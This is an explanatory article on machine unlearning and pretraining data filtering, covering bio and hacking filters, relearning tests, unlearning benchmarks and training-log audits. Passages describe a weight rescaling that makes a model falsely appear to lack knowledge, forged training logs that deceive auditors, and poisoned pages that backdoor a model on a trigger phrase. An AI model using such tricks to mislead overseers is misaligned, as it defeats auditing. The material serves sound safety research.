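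The weak filter treated the main corpus the same way but gave flagged documents in the final stage a second check. A classifier trained on about 198,000 labelled examples scored each part of a document from 0 to 1 for how likely it was to be about the subject. The filter deleted the document if any part scored above 0.0105, which removed 4.96 percent of the final stage. A similar filter with a threshold of 0.5 removed 2.02 percent. O'Brien and colleagues chose the low threshold because they preferred to remove too much rather than too little.

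Filtering removed documents including a Wikipedia entry on a college basketball tournament cut short by Covid-19, a report on oil prices, and programmers' advice on protecting software from reverse engineering. In a test on labelled documents, the keyword list caught 98 percent of the relevant ones, but 56 percent of the documents it flagged were irrelevant. The filtered models are therefore reference models for removing the dangerous subject along with some unrelated material.

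O'Brien and colleagues kept the number of training tokens the same despite the deletions, so the filtered models went through the remaining text slightly more than once. For the weak filter's final stage, they replaced deleted documents with ones that contained the keywords but passed the classifier. This kept the share of scientific text about the same, so a lower score on WMDP-Bio would be harder to attribute to a general lack of scientific text.

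### What the filtered models lacked

The original benchmark was easy to game, since always choosing the longest answer scored 46 percent. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped 405 questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. In a second test, they showed the model no list of options and measured how probable it found each answer. Guessing gives 25 percent on both tests. They tried every combination of the keyword list alone and the list plus classifier:

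| Filter in main training | Filter in final stage | Multiple choice | Answers scored separately | Average on general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Keywords | Keywords | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Keywords | Keywords and classifier | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Keywords and classifier | Keywords and classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |
| Keywords and classifier | Keywords | 36.8% | 25.2% | 56.2% |

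The filtered models did about as well as guessing when each answer was scored separately. On multiple choice, they kept at least half of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing. Some of that remaining lead may come from clues in the options that the screening missed, and some from ordinary biology that the filters left in.

The filtered models might also have scored lower because they had less practice with multiple-choice questions. To check, O'Brien and colleagues trained one filtered model and the unfiltered one on about 99,000 such questions, screened with the same keywords. Both models gained about two points, so the gap remained roughly ten points.

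The unfiltered model also had little knowledge of the subject. O'Brien and colleagues trained it only until it reached 50 percent on the original benchmark, so the experiment shows that filtering can remove a modest amount of knowledge from a fairly small model. A larger model might learn more from the passages the filter missed.

### The same questions with the answer supplied

O'Brien and colleagues then wrote 1,000 new questions from the abstracts of the removed papers, with help from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They asked the models each question with and without the abstract in the prompt, and the filtered models did well when they had the abstract. The filters had removed facts, but the models could still read a technical passage and use it, a skill they could learn from any scientific text. A filtered model with a search tool could therefore look up much of what it lacks.

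Circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a trained model's internal activity on dangerous text, made the models worse at using the abstracts. But no combination of safeguards worked when O'Brien and colleagues both fine-tuned a model on the subject and gave it the abstract.

### A programming model without the hacking material

In October 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks while making Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model with about three trillion weights. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026) quotes the company as not wanting open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot noticed that the model's hacking skill was growing during later training. According to Maier, the company traced the growth to security-related text in a general data mixture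 and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, then removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

Moonshot also trained a version without the removal and compared the two on an in-house test. The model receives a program's source code, the compiled program and a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw, and has three attempts to exploit it. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports the scores in the second column below. The third column is a guess at what they mean, since all four are exactly what a test of 21 tasks would give:

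| Model | Score | Tasks solved, if there were 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% | 7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% | 17 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% | 18 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, nothing removed | 90.5% | 19 |

If that guess is right, the released model completed two fewer tasks than the unfiltered version, a difference that could easily be luck. Even if the drop is real, the released model still scored 48 points higher than K3, compared with 57 for the unfiltered version. If the material Moonshot identified had been the main source of the skill, removing it should have brought the score much closer to K3's.

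One explanation is that general programming text and practice are enough. A programmer who can explain why writing past the end of a list crashes a program understands the kind of flaw an attacker looks for. Bug reports, software updates and code reviews are full of such explanations, and a model trained on none of them would be a poor programmer. The test also supplies the source code and a hint, so it measures skill more than memorized facts, as O'Brien and colleagues' questions do when they come with the abstract.

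But Moonshot's comparison doesn't rule out two other explanations. Moonshot may have failed to remove a lot of security text. And its Kimi blog describes K3.1 Pro as a post-trained version of K3, so the new model started from K3's weights and kept whatever K3 had learned about security in pretraining. Better programming practice may have taught the model to use that knowledge. Testing how much general programming text can do alone would require pretraining a model without the security material.

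### Working out a fact that no document states

A model can also recover a removed fact from the documents that remain. Treutlein and colleagues showed this in 2024 by fine-tuning language models on sentences that each gave the distance between a known city and a place identified only as "City 50337". When the researchers later asked what the city was, without including the distances in the prompt, a model could answer that it was Paris and use this to answer further questions about the city.

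The distances contain enough information to identify the place. Suppose it is 344 kilometres from London and 1,053 from Madrid. Each distance puts it somewhere on a circle, and the two circles cross at Paris and at a spot in the English Channel south of Plymouth. A third distance, 878 kilometres from Berlin, rules out the spot in the Channel. Surprisingly, the model combined facts from separate training examples without writing out any reasoning.

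A filter that judges one document at a time can't prevent this. No document says that City 50337 is Paris, so the filter would have to delete the distances, each of which is harmless on its own.

The experiment favoured the model in two ways. The model already knew about Paris and only had to connect a label to it, whereas someone removing a dangerous subject hopes the model has no such knowledge. The fine-tuning data also consisted almost entirely of clues, which on the web would be scattered among billions of unrelated sentences. Treutlein and colleagues found the effect unreliable, especially in smaller models and for more complicated facts. However, they used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Models have since become far better at reasoning, so they may also be better at recovering facts this way.

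### Never having seen a statement and not knowing it

"Never seen" describes the training data, while "doesn't know" describes what the model can do. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) makes the difference precise. Let H be a random sample of harmful documents and Θ the weights of a model trained only on safe documents, drawn independently of H. Then

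I(H; Θ) = 0

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. The weights reveal nothing about which harmful documents are in the sample. But the model may still be able to do what the documents describe, because safe text can teach the same skills. In the same way, a student who has never seen an exam paper knows nothing about which questions are on it and may still pass.

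Exact unlearning leaves in place whatever the model can learn from the remaining text, so a model that has unlearned hacking manuals may rightly keep the ability to find flaws in software. Researchers disagree about whether unlearning should also remove what a model can derive. A safety policy, though, limits what the model can do, regardless of which data it learned the ability from.

The two standards can rank the same methods differently. On O'Brien and colleagues' multiple-choice test, circuit breaking lowered the score slightly more than filtering did. This made it a better safeguard against someone asking questions, but the score was too low to match that of a model that had never seen the documents, since such models scored higher.

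If a filtered model is still dangerous, its developer can filter out a wider range of text, which for hacking could mean removing much of the text that teaches a model to program well. The developer can instead keep the general text and suppress the ability afterwards. Either may be sensible, but a developer who suppresses the ability can no longer justify the result by saying that the model behaves as if it had never seen the material.

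A higher score doesn't always mean more knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues trained filtered models on versions of the removed papers that Claude had rewritten to be false. They hoped this would make the subject harder to learn, but fine-tuning on the false papers often raised the models' scores. They suspect that the papers made the models familiar enough with biological concepts to choose plausible answers.

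### When subjects share the same weights

Removing a subject from a finished model is difficult partly because the model uses many of the same weights for other subjects, which researchers call entanglement. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, tested how much this matters. They trained six models with 254 million weights each on the same English Wikipedia articles, but separated biology from other subjects to different degrees. Biology articles make up about 3.7 percent of the tokens.

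The training method from *Beyond Data Filtering* separates the subjects by reserving a small group of weights in each layer for biology. When the model trains on a biology article, only the reserved weights change. For a random tenth of the other articles, the program switches the reserved weights off, so the model learns to work without them. The remaining articles change all the weights as usual. The six models were trained with this method for the last 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 percent of their training steps.

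Wybitul and colleagues checked the separation by comparing the models' internal activity on biology articles and on other articles. The separation increased with the share of special training, most sharply between 40 and 60 percent. They then applied three unlearning methods to every model, stopping each run soon after the model became worse at predicting biology than a model trained without the biology articles.

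They compared the models at the point where unlearning had lowered the typical probability of each correct token in biology articles by about a third. The last column gives the damage to unrelated subjects in the most separated models, as a share of the damage in the ordinary one:

| Unlearning method | How it works | Relative damage |
|---|---|---|
| WGA | Trains the model to predict biology worse and other text well | About a quarter |
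| WDR | Trains on other text while pushing the weights away from their original values | About three quarters |
| RMU | Randomises internal activity on biology | About a quarter |

With WGA, the six models fell into two groups, and those with special training for up to 40 percent of the steps suffered more damage than those with 60 percent or more. The differences under WDR were within the margin of error. RMU did little damage to any of the models, and the one with 20 percent special training did as well as the most separated ones. Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that their training method may have changed more than entanglement, but the data and the unlearning methods were the same throughout.

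Unlearning biology hurt performance on medicine, chemistry and earth science more than on subjects further from biology. Some of this damage may be appropriate, because a model that had never trained on a biology article would probably predict medical articles worse too. Wybitul and colleagues measured the damage from each model's own starting point, which counts that expected decline as a side effect. Comparing the scores on medicine with those of the model trained without biology would show how much of the damage was excessive. The same kind of comparison would help assess the result from Jha and colleagues, where unlearning fifty songs and books also removed the wording of others.

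The problem is even plainer with image generators. *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026) measures how well a generator still draws related things after unlearning a concept. The average score over four methods was 65.0 for "snake", the least entangled of five concepts, and 58.8 for "car", the most entangled, though the trend was weaker within each method. The related things for "snake" were cobras, pythons, rattlesnakes and other snakes. A generator that had never seen a snake could hardly draw a rattlesnake, so a method with a perfect score on this test would have failed to imitate the reference model.

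### How quickly the subject comes back

A model that fails every question about a subject may lack the knowledge or may have it but be unable to use it. One way to tell is to fine-tune the model on the subject and see how fast it improves. If training on a few examples restores far more knowledge than those examples could have taught, the model presumably had the rest already.

O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on the WMDP-Bio papers for up to 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the models with safeguards added after training. This is good evidence that the filtered models had less knowledge to recover, though 305 million tokens is only about 1/1,800 of their original training.

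In a more revealing test, they fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia text not chosen for the subject. The filtered models' scores stayed the same, while the circuit-broken model quickly recovered its knowledge of the subject. The new text could hardly have taught the model that knowledge, so it must have had most of it all along.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) measures relearning by how much fine-tuning a model needs to match one trained on unfiltered data. For models with 1.8 billion weights, these are the amounts relative to a model unlearned with RMU:

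| How the developer removed the subject | Fine-tuning tokens needed |
|---|---|
| RMU, after training | 1 |
| Deleting whole documents | 1.5 times as many |
| Keeping the relevant tokens but not training the model to predict them | 3 times as many |
| Deleting the relevant tokens | 13 times as many |

A developer could describe the models in both the second and last rows as trained without the subject, yet one took almost nine times as much fine-tuning as the other. Deleting whole documents probably leaves many relevant sentences in documents that are mainly about something else. The model in the second row was also only slightly slower to relearn than the unlearned model, so a modest difference in speed is weak evidence of whether a model ever saw the data.

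Relearning speed also depends on things unrelated to the subject. A model that knows plenty of general biology will learn virology quickly even if it has never seen any. And two models that give identical answers can learn at different speeds. Suppose a tiny model multiplies its input by two weights, a and b, so that only the product ab affects its output. In one training step, the product changes by an amount proportional to

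a² + b²

With a = b = 1, this sum is 2. With a = 8 and b = 1/8, the product is still 1, so the model gives the same outputs, but the sum is about 64, and the first step changes the product 32 times as much.

*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* applies a rescaling of this kind to real language models. After 293 steps of fine-tuning, an unfiltered model reached 68.9 percent accuracy on the training examples and a filtered one reached 58.5 percent. Rescaling the filtered model did not change its answers before fine-tuning, but it raised the accuracy after fine-tuning to 69.3 percent. The researchers could also slow the unfiltered model until it learned more slowly than the filtered one. The rescaling takes a single pass over some of the weights and needs no training, so a developer could use it to make a model appear to lack knowledge.

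*DETER* (2026) explicitly aims for slow relearning as a safeguard. It uses the dangerous text during pretraining to make the subject harder to learn later, and compares the result with filtering. To the extent this works, a model will be slow to learn a subject because it has seen the data.

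## Invented authors and inserted passages

Anyone who removes a real text from a training corpus also has to decide which of its copies, quotations and summaries to remove. Researchers can avoid most of those decisions by inventing the text instead. If they make up an author today, no existing web page mentions her. They can then train one model with the invented text and one without it, knowing exactly how the two corpora differ.

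### Two hundred fictitious authors

For *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors. In their first attempt, GPT-4 gave most of the authors birth years between 1970 and 1980 and filled their book titles with words like "echoes" and "whispers". To make the authors more original, the researchers chose each one's birthplace, birth year, genre and parents' jobs in advance, and took words for the titles from a list of real books.

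The researchers fine-tuned two existing models on all 4,000 questions, then used several unlearning methods to remove what the models had learned about 2, 10 or 20 of the invented authors. The reference model is the same base model fine-tuned only on questions about the other invented authors. Producing it takes little compute because only the fine-tuning has to be repeated.

To compare the two, Maini and colleagues calculate a truth ratio for each question about a forgotten author:

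truth ratio = average of P(wrong answer)^(1/length) ÷ P(right answer)^(1/length)

P is the probability the model gives to an answer, and length is the number of tokens in it. Raising P to the power 1/length gives a typical probability per token, so long answers are not at a disadvantage. The ratio divides the average for five wrong answers, such as "Romance" for an author of historical fiction, by the value for a paraphrase of the right answer. It uses a paraphrase because fine-tuning inflates the probability of the exact wording. If a model gives the paraphrase 0.8 per token and the wrong answers 0.4 on average, the ratio is 0.5. A model that knows nothing about the author should have a ratio near 1.

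### A small example of the test

Suppose there are only five questions, and the two models have these ratios, sorted from low to high:

| Model | Truth ratios |
|---|---|
| Reference | 0.7, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.3 |
| Unlearned | 0.3, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8, 1.2 |

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test looks for the value x at which the two lists differ most in the share of ratios at or below x:

D = largest value of |F_U(x) − F_R(x)|

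F_U(x) is that share for the unlearned model and F_R(x) the share for the reference. At x = 0.6, three of the five unlearned ratios are at or below x and none of the reference ratios are, so D is 0.6. With n questions for each model, the p-value is approximately

p ≈ 2 · e^(−nD²)

or about 0.33 here. If the ratios came from the same distribution, a gap this large would turn up about a third of the time. TOFU treats a high p-value as a sign of good unlearning and calls it forget quality.

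The p-value depends heavily on the number of questions. The second column below applies the formula to a fixed gap of 0.2. The other two columns give results that Maini and colleagues measured by comparing the reference model with a model that had undergone no unlearning and with the base model before any fine-tuning:

| Questions | p for a gap of 0.2 | p, no unlearning | p, base model |
|---|---|---|---|
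| 40 | 0.40 | 0.0005 | 0.17 |
| 200 | 0.0007 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.03 |
| 400 | 0.0000002 | 1 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 0.003 |

A gap of 0.2 would easily pass the usual threshold of 0.05 with 40 questions but fail badly with 200. In the last column, the base model fails with 200 or 400 questions even though it had never seen any of the authors. It also lacks the fine-tuning on the other authors, and that fine-tuning presumably changes how a model answers such questions. "Never seen" is therefore not specific enough, even for invented authors, without a description of what the model did train on.

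A high p-value means only that the test found no difference, and the test can miss one in several ways. It pools the questions, so if the unlearned model had the same five ratios as the reference but on different questions, D would be 0 and p would be 1. The ratio also cancels out the absolute probabilities. Maini and colleagues warn that a model producing gibberish may therefore pass by assigning equally low probabilities to right and wrong answers. To guard against this, they also measure how well a model answers questions about the remaining authors, real authors and the world in general. No method reached a p-value of 0.05 on the smallest forget set, and on the larger ones, the unlearned models with high p-values had become unusable.

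Forget quality also depends on which wording of the right answer is scored. Cho and colleagues used gradient ascent, which trains a model to make the forgotten answers less probable, on a Llama model. Its forget quality, which they report as a logarithm with 0 as the ideal, improved from −20.73 to −5.03, which is still a clear failure but looks like progress. Yet when they asked about the parents of one fictitious author, the model repeated the original answer word for word, including the father's work as a florist and the mother's as a game developer. The paraphrases had become less probable but the exact wording had not, and scoring the exact wording gave a much worse result. *CLEAR* (2024), which adds questions about pictures, also found that a higher p-value doesn't reliably mean a closer match, because the p-value is not monotonic.

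### A reference model that doesn't score zero

Real text can work almost as well as invented text if it is newer than the base model. In *MUSE*, Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 on BBC news articles published after the model's release, and fine-tuned a reference model without the articles to be forgotten. They did the same with the Harry Potter books, using a base model whose pretraining data did not contain them.

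They scored recital by giving a model the start of a forgotten passage and measuring how many words its continuation shared, in order, with the real one. They scored knowledge the same way, using questions about the text. A score of 100 is a perfect match:

| Model | News, recital | News, knowledge | Books, recital | Books, knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 58.4 | 63.9 | 99.8 | 59.4 |
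| Reference | 20.8 | 33.1 | 14.3 | 28.9 |
| Gradient ascent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The reference model scores well above zero, partly because some answers are easy to guess and any two English sentences on the same subject share words. Its score on the books may also reflect real knowledge of them, since it trained on a Harry Potter fan encyclopedia and its base model had presumably seen quotations. Gradient ascent scored zero because it ruined the model, which also scored zero on the text it was supposed to keep.

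Lee and colleagues nevertheless count any score below the reference's as a success on these two measures. On their privacy measure, they treat overshooting as a failure, because if a model assigns much lower probability to the forgotten articles than to articles it never trained on, the difference reveals that someone tried to remove them.

### Hubble

TOFU and MUSE both add their targets during fine-tuning, whereas most deletion requests would concern text from pretraining. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *HUBBLE*, planted text in pretraining data instead. Their eight main models cover every combination of two sizes (1 or 8 billion weights), two corpus lengths (100 or 500 billion tokens) and two versions of the data. The standard version is ordinary web text. The perturbed version is the same text with these additions:

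| Risk | Inserted text |
|---|---|
| Copyright | Passages from popular and little-read Project Gutenberg books and from recent Wikipedia articles; one sentence from each of many pairs with the same meaning |
| Privacy | Invented biographies, European human rights judgments, and chats under random usernames |
| Test contamination | Questions from seven benchmarks, including MMLU and PIQA |

A typical invented biography describes Dora Sloan, a competitive diver born in Phoenix in 1968. Wei and colleagues randomly assigned each text to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, using fewer levels for the smaller datasets. They inserted each copy between two existing documents so that it looked like any other document and was never split. The copies totaled 79.9 million tokens, or 0.08 percent of the smaller corpus.

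Only some of these texts were new, so the researchers also searched the web data for matches and deleted 7,540 documents. A manual check suggested that few of the deletions were mistakes, but it didn't measure how many copies the search missed. Any missed copies are in both versions of the corpus, so the comparison still measures the effect of adding 16 copies of a Gutenberg passage, but the standard model may have seen the passage too.

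Wei and colleagues trained only one model for each combination, so chance could affect the result for any single text, as it does when researchers remove one example. But they assigned the number of copies at random across many texts, so they could average over texts instead of seeds.

More copies led to stronger memorization, and the larger models needed fewer of them. With 16 copies of a biography, the 8-billion-weight model trained on the smaller corpus could pick out a missing detail almost every time when given the rest of the biography, but did much worse when given only the name. The same number of copies had less effect in the larger corpus on nearly every test. In the smaller corpus, a single copy of each benchmark question raised accuracy on three of the benchmarks. But training on some of a benchmark's questions brought little or no improvement on the others, unlike in the fine-tuning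 experiments on murder mysteries.

Whether a model appears to have seen a passage also depends on the measure. When a Wikipedia passage appeared four times in training, the 8-billion-weight model gave it a measurably higher probability than passages it had not trained on, but was no more likely to recite it. A difference in recitation appeared only at 16 copies. In the tests on chats, the model scored close to chance when it was given a username and had to choose that user's personality from ten descriptions, but when given the description, it picked the right username from ten up to 34 percent of the time.

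### Early copies and reworded copies

To test whether timing matters, Wei and colleagues trained six more models with 1 billion weights each, inserting the text in only one half or one quarter of the run. At the end of training, the model trained on all the copies in the first quarter showed no sign of having memorized them, while the model trained on them in the last quarter had memorized more than one trained on the same copies spread throughout the run.

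The first of these models trained on the text, but its results on these tests look like those of a model that never did. It may still retain traces of the text, since Wei and colleagues say their tests give only a lower bound on what a model has memorized. But if a company only needs its model to behave like a reference model, a model that saw the text long enough ago may meet that standard without any unlearning.

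They also trained models on many rewordings of each biography and MMLU question instead of exact copies. With many copies, the larger of these models supplied personal details from a name alone better than the model trained on exact repeats. Varied wording seems to have helped the model associate the facts with the person instead of with one sentence. So ten sites summarising the writer's article could teach a model its facts better than ten sites reposting it. After training on reworded MMLU questions, however, the model still failed the originals. A biography states its facts directly, which may make them easier to learn from a few rewordings than the answer to an exam question.

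Finally, Wei and colleagues tried to unlearn half of the texts that had appeared 256 times while keeping the other half. They wanted a model that matched the standard model on the first half and the perturbed model on everything else. None of the three methods they tried achieved this, and all three also damaged the model's performance on the texts it should have kept, as happened with the songs and books in CleanSlate. They never trained a model with only the second half inserted, so they set the goal by combining two models' scores. This assumes that the inserted texts hardly affect each other. They have some evidence for this, because three models that each received only the copyright, privacy or benchmark texts behaved like the model that received all of them.

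### Closer in scores, farther apart inside

Khan, Laga and Sohel (2026), in *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning*, show how much the choice of measure can change the result even when a reference model exists. They fine-tuned models on 1,000 multiple-choice questions about pictures, 100 of which the models were later meant to forget. They trained the reference models on only the other 900.

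Before measuring anything, Khan and colleagues checked for repeated questions and removed them. MMBench, one of their two question sets, has 4,377 entries but only 1,175 different questions, because it repeats each question with the options in a different order. If someone draws 1,000 entries at random and marks some to be forgotten, about half of the marked entries will have a copy among those that stay.

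They then measured how far each unlearned model was from the reference in accuracy:

distance = |difference on forgotten questions| + |difference on kept questions|

The reference models still answered 77 to 85 percent of the forgotten questions correctly, because a model can often answer from the picture without having seen the question before. One original model scored 99 percent on the forgotten questions and 95 percent on the kept ones, while its reference scored 81 and 96. Adding the differences between their scores gives a distance of 0.18 + 0.01 = 0.19. If unlearning reduced the original model's score on the forgotten questions to zero and left its score on the kept ones unchanged, the distance would rise to 0.82, so doing nothing would have been better.

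Of 234 unlearned models, 170 were healthy, meaning that they still answered at least 70 percent of the kept questions. Khan and colleagues compared each with the model it started from:

| Measure | Healthy models that moved closer to the reference |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on forgotten and kept questions | 132 of 170 (78%) |
| Probabilities given to possible answers | 65 of 170 (38%) |
| Internal activity on forgotten questions | 11 of 170 (6%) |

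The other 159 models, or 94 percent, ended up farther from the reference in internal activity, typically by 13 to 31 percent. This doesn't show that they all failed, because any change to a model's weights tends to move its internal activity. Each setting also had only one reference model, so the experiment doesn't show how far apart two reference models with different seeds would be.

In *Erased, but Not Gone*, Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) make that comparison for image classifiers, using ten models retrained without one class of pictures. They measured how similarly two models represent the forgotten pictures, on a scale where 1 is the highest similarity. An eleventh retrained model scored 0.80 on average against the ten. A model unlearned with a method called SCRUB scored 0.52, which is too far below 0.80 for seed noise to explain and lower than the original model's 0.58. Yet like the retrained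 model, the SCRUB model never recognised the forgotten class and got about 99 percent of the other pictures right.

Whether the gap matters depends on a person's access to the model. If the outputs match, a user who can only send questions will never notice it, but someone who can download and fine-tune the model might. Yong and colleagues found that internal differences were, in many cases, associated with faster relearning.

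Khan and colleagues also found a difference that can be detected without access to the weights. They trained some models with the answer options in several orders, so that the models learned the answers themselves, then applied the same unlearning as before. The unlearned models got some of the forgotten science questions wrong in the original order but answered 25 percent of those correctly in every other order, compared with 6 percent for the reference. On MMBench the figures were 9 and 7 percent, so the hidden knowledge appeared in only one of the two question sets.

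### What should count as unlearning

Many papers report unlearning without comparing the model to a reference model. According to Yoon and colleagues, some later users of TOFU dropped this comparison and only checked whether a model still gave the original answers. Yoon and colleagues reserve "unlearning" for results that meet the retraining standard and would call this suppression.

Their main argument concerns derived capabilities, which are abilities that a model gained from the forget set and can use far beyond it. Suppose a company trains its model on worked mathematics solutions taken from a rival's model without permission, and the model gets better at mathematics in general. The company later teaches it to refuse those problems. The model will pass a test that uses only those problems, although the company has kept nearly all the benefit. If a model trained without the solutions would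 be worse at mathematics, a properly unlearned model has to be worse too. The test should use new problems, with the reference model's score as the target.

An attacker may poison training data with pages that cause a model to misbehave whenever a certain phrase appears. Unlearning those pages is useful only if the misbehaviour stops, whether or not the model can still recite them. Yoon and colleagues cite experiments by Pawelczyk and colleagues in which existing unlearning methods often failed to stop it.

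There is a good case for judging outputs instead. If a chatbot gives out someone's home address, that person wants it to stop, and matching a reference model may not achieve that, because the reference model can learn the address from another page. A reference model may also invent an answer where a refusal would be better. A company can also check outputs without access to the training data or an expensive retraining run.

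Yoon and colleagues accept all of these as reasonable goals and object only to the shared name, because readers can't tell from it which one a paper addresses. They add that output goals depend on policy in a way that deletion does not. "Forget Stephen King" might cover his life, his novels or the films based on them, while a forget set is a definite list.

This contrast is weaker than they suggest. The list is definite once written, but writing one for a song quoted in 147 documents takes the same kind of judgement. The argument from derived capabilities is stronger, but it is hard to apply because the reference model is missing. Without that model or a reasonable substitute, we can't tell how much the rival's solutions contributed, since the company's model might have become good at mathematics anyway.

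The name matters less than what the model is compared with. If a company promises someone that its model won't reveal their address, it should test whether the model does, including when the question is reworded. A promise to give up what the company gained from a dataset requires comparison with a reference model trained without that dataset, because a model can refuse to answer and still retain the gain.

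### From planted text to real text

Planted text is most useful for answering questions about cause. On the real web, a passage that appears 256 times is usually a licence, a prayer or an advertisement, so it is hard to separate the effect of repetition from the effect of the type of text. Inserting passages at random separates the two effects. There is little reason to doubt that Hubble's broad results, on the number of copies and when they appear, also hold for natural text in models of similar size.

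The exact numbers are less likely to carry over. Natural copies differ by a few words, get quoted in part and appear in clusters, whereas most of Hubble's are identical and evenly scattered. TOFU and MUSE put the target at the end of training, which is when Hubble's models memorized the most. Khan and colleagues caution that knowledge from fine-tuning may be easier to remove than knowledge from pretraining.

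An unlearning method that can't remove one invented author without damaging the model's knowledge of the others probably won't do better with a real person, whose life overlaps with other people's in the data. Success on invented authors would be weaker evidence, because the researchers give the method a complete forget set. Maini and colleagues acknowledge that finding the forget set is a major problem and that TOFU leaves it out.

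Invented people also leave no traces in documents about other people. If Dora Sloan were a real diver, her name would appear in competition results and in interviews with her rivals, and her wins would have changed other divers' placings. Those records would remain if her biography were deleted. Hubble includes one modest test of how much such related text matters. Wei and colleagues expected passages from popular books to be easier to memorize because more of the web discusses those books. The smaller models showed no difference, and the larger ones showed only a slight one. That is mildly reassuring about reciting passages, but it is only weak evidence about facts, which a model can learn from discussion of a book without seeing the book.

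Even an invented author doesn't stay unknown after publication. TOFU's questions and answers have been online since January 2024, and papers about unlearning quote them. A base model trained on newer web data may already have learned about the florist and the game developer, so anyone who wants to use that model would have to search its training corpus for copies or invent another author.

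## Whether a finished model can show what it was trained on

Researchers who plant invented text know exactly what each of their models trained on, but in a dispute usually only the developer knows. Suppose the writer believes a company trained its model on her article, and the company denies it. Nobody will retrain the finished model, so the available evidence is the model's behaviour and whatever training records the company kept.

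### Two training histories for the same weights

Each training step usually changes the weights by an average over the examples in a batch, so a different batch with the same average would change them in the same way. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, used this to show that a company could claim to have removed an example without changing the model, a technique they call forging.

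A model with a single weight, θ, is enough to see how it works. Suppose the training data are numbers, and the loss on each is half its squared distance from θ. A training step then moves θ part of the way towards the mean of the batch:

new θ = θ − η · (θ − mean of the batch)

Let θ be 10 and the step size η be 0.5. The batch contains 3 and 9, with 9 standing for the writer's article. Its mean is 6, so θ moves to 8. A batch of 5 and 7 has the same mean and also moves θ to 8. Training continues from 8 in both cases, so the same later batches produce the same finished model. A company that trained on 3 and 9 can write 5 and 7 in its records, and anyone who recomputes the step will still get 8.

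A real model has millions or billions of weights, and the replacement batch has to change all of them by nearly the right amount. Thudi and colleagues searched for such a batch by drawing many random batches that lacked the example and keeping the one that came closest to the right change. They also proved that a close match becomes almost certain as batches get larger if the data come from the same source, because the averages of large batches differ very little.

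Forging is trivial when the data has an exact copy. If another site reposted the article word for word, replacing the writer's page with the repost in a batch gives exactly the same training step. Thudi and colleagues compare this to building a castle from Lego bricks lent by friends, two of whom lent identical bricks. If one of them asks for a brick back, the builder can return the other friend's spare without changing the castle.

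Two identical files of weights can therefore come from different training runs, one with the article and one without. "Never seen" describes how someone trained the model, and the weights alone aren't enough to establish that. Thudi and colleagues conclude that unlearning is well defined only for the procedure, which fits the definition of exact unlearning as a property of procedures.

This doesn't make the two training histories equally likely. If a model recites three of the writer's paragraphs, it is possible in principle, but very hard to believe, that no copy of them was ever in the training data. So the weights can be evidence of what a model was trained on even when they can't prove it.

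### Auditing the training log

A company could try to show whether it trained a model on a particular example by keeping a log of the batch used at each training step and the weights before and after it. An auditor can repeat a step with the listed batch and compare the result with the recorded weights. In *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?*, Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri (2023) showed how a company might use a forged log to deny a correct accusation. They forged logs that they counted as valid for at least 98.8 percent of the training examples in a set of handwritten digits and 87.8 percent in CIFAR-10.

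They could not do it for unusual examples, and the one-weight model suggests why. Suppose the batch had been 3 and 90, which have a mean of 46.5. If every other number in the data is below 10, no batch without the 90 has a mean close to that. A company would therefore find it hardest to deny training on the most distinctive texts.

The success rates also depend on how large a mismatch the auditor accepts. If the best replacement for 3 and 9 is 5 and 8, the auditor calculates a new θ of 8.25, while the logged value is 8. A genuine log can also be slightly off, because computers round their results and different hardware may add the same numbers in a different order. The auditor has to accept mismatches as large as these errors but no larger.

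In *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024), Suliman, Halimi and colleagues measured the errors from forging and from hardware for several types of network trained on tables, images and text. Existing forging methods, including Kong and colleagues', often produced errors several orders of magnitude larger than hardware did. An auditor who sets the tolerance at the level of hardware noise would catch them easily. Baluta and colleagues had earlier argued for allowing no error, and proved that existing methods can't forge a step exactly. Suliman and colleagues think this is too strict when the original hardware and software are no longer available.

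A better forging method might still exist. For simple networks, Suliman and colleagues expressed the search for an exact match as a set of linear equations, which can have infinitely many solutions. Almost all of these are useless because they require pictures with impossible pixel values or labels that blend several classes. They conjecture that finding a usable solution may be computationally infeasible, but they haven't proved it.

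A careful audit can do much of what Thudi and colleagues asked for if the company kept a detailed log. Saving 7 billion weights, at two bytes each, after each of Pythia's 143,000 steps would take about two million gigabytes. With fewer saved copies, the auditor has to repeat longer stretches of training, and small errors build up. *OVIG* (2026) describes a check on recorded stretches of training that is meant to catch even a provider who changed one token of the declared input. Spot checks are likely to miss a single forged step. If the company altered only the step that used the article, an auditor who repeats a random 1 percent of the steps has a 1 percent chance of testing that step.

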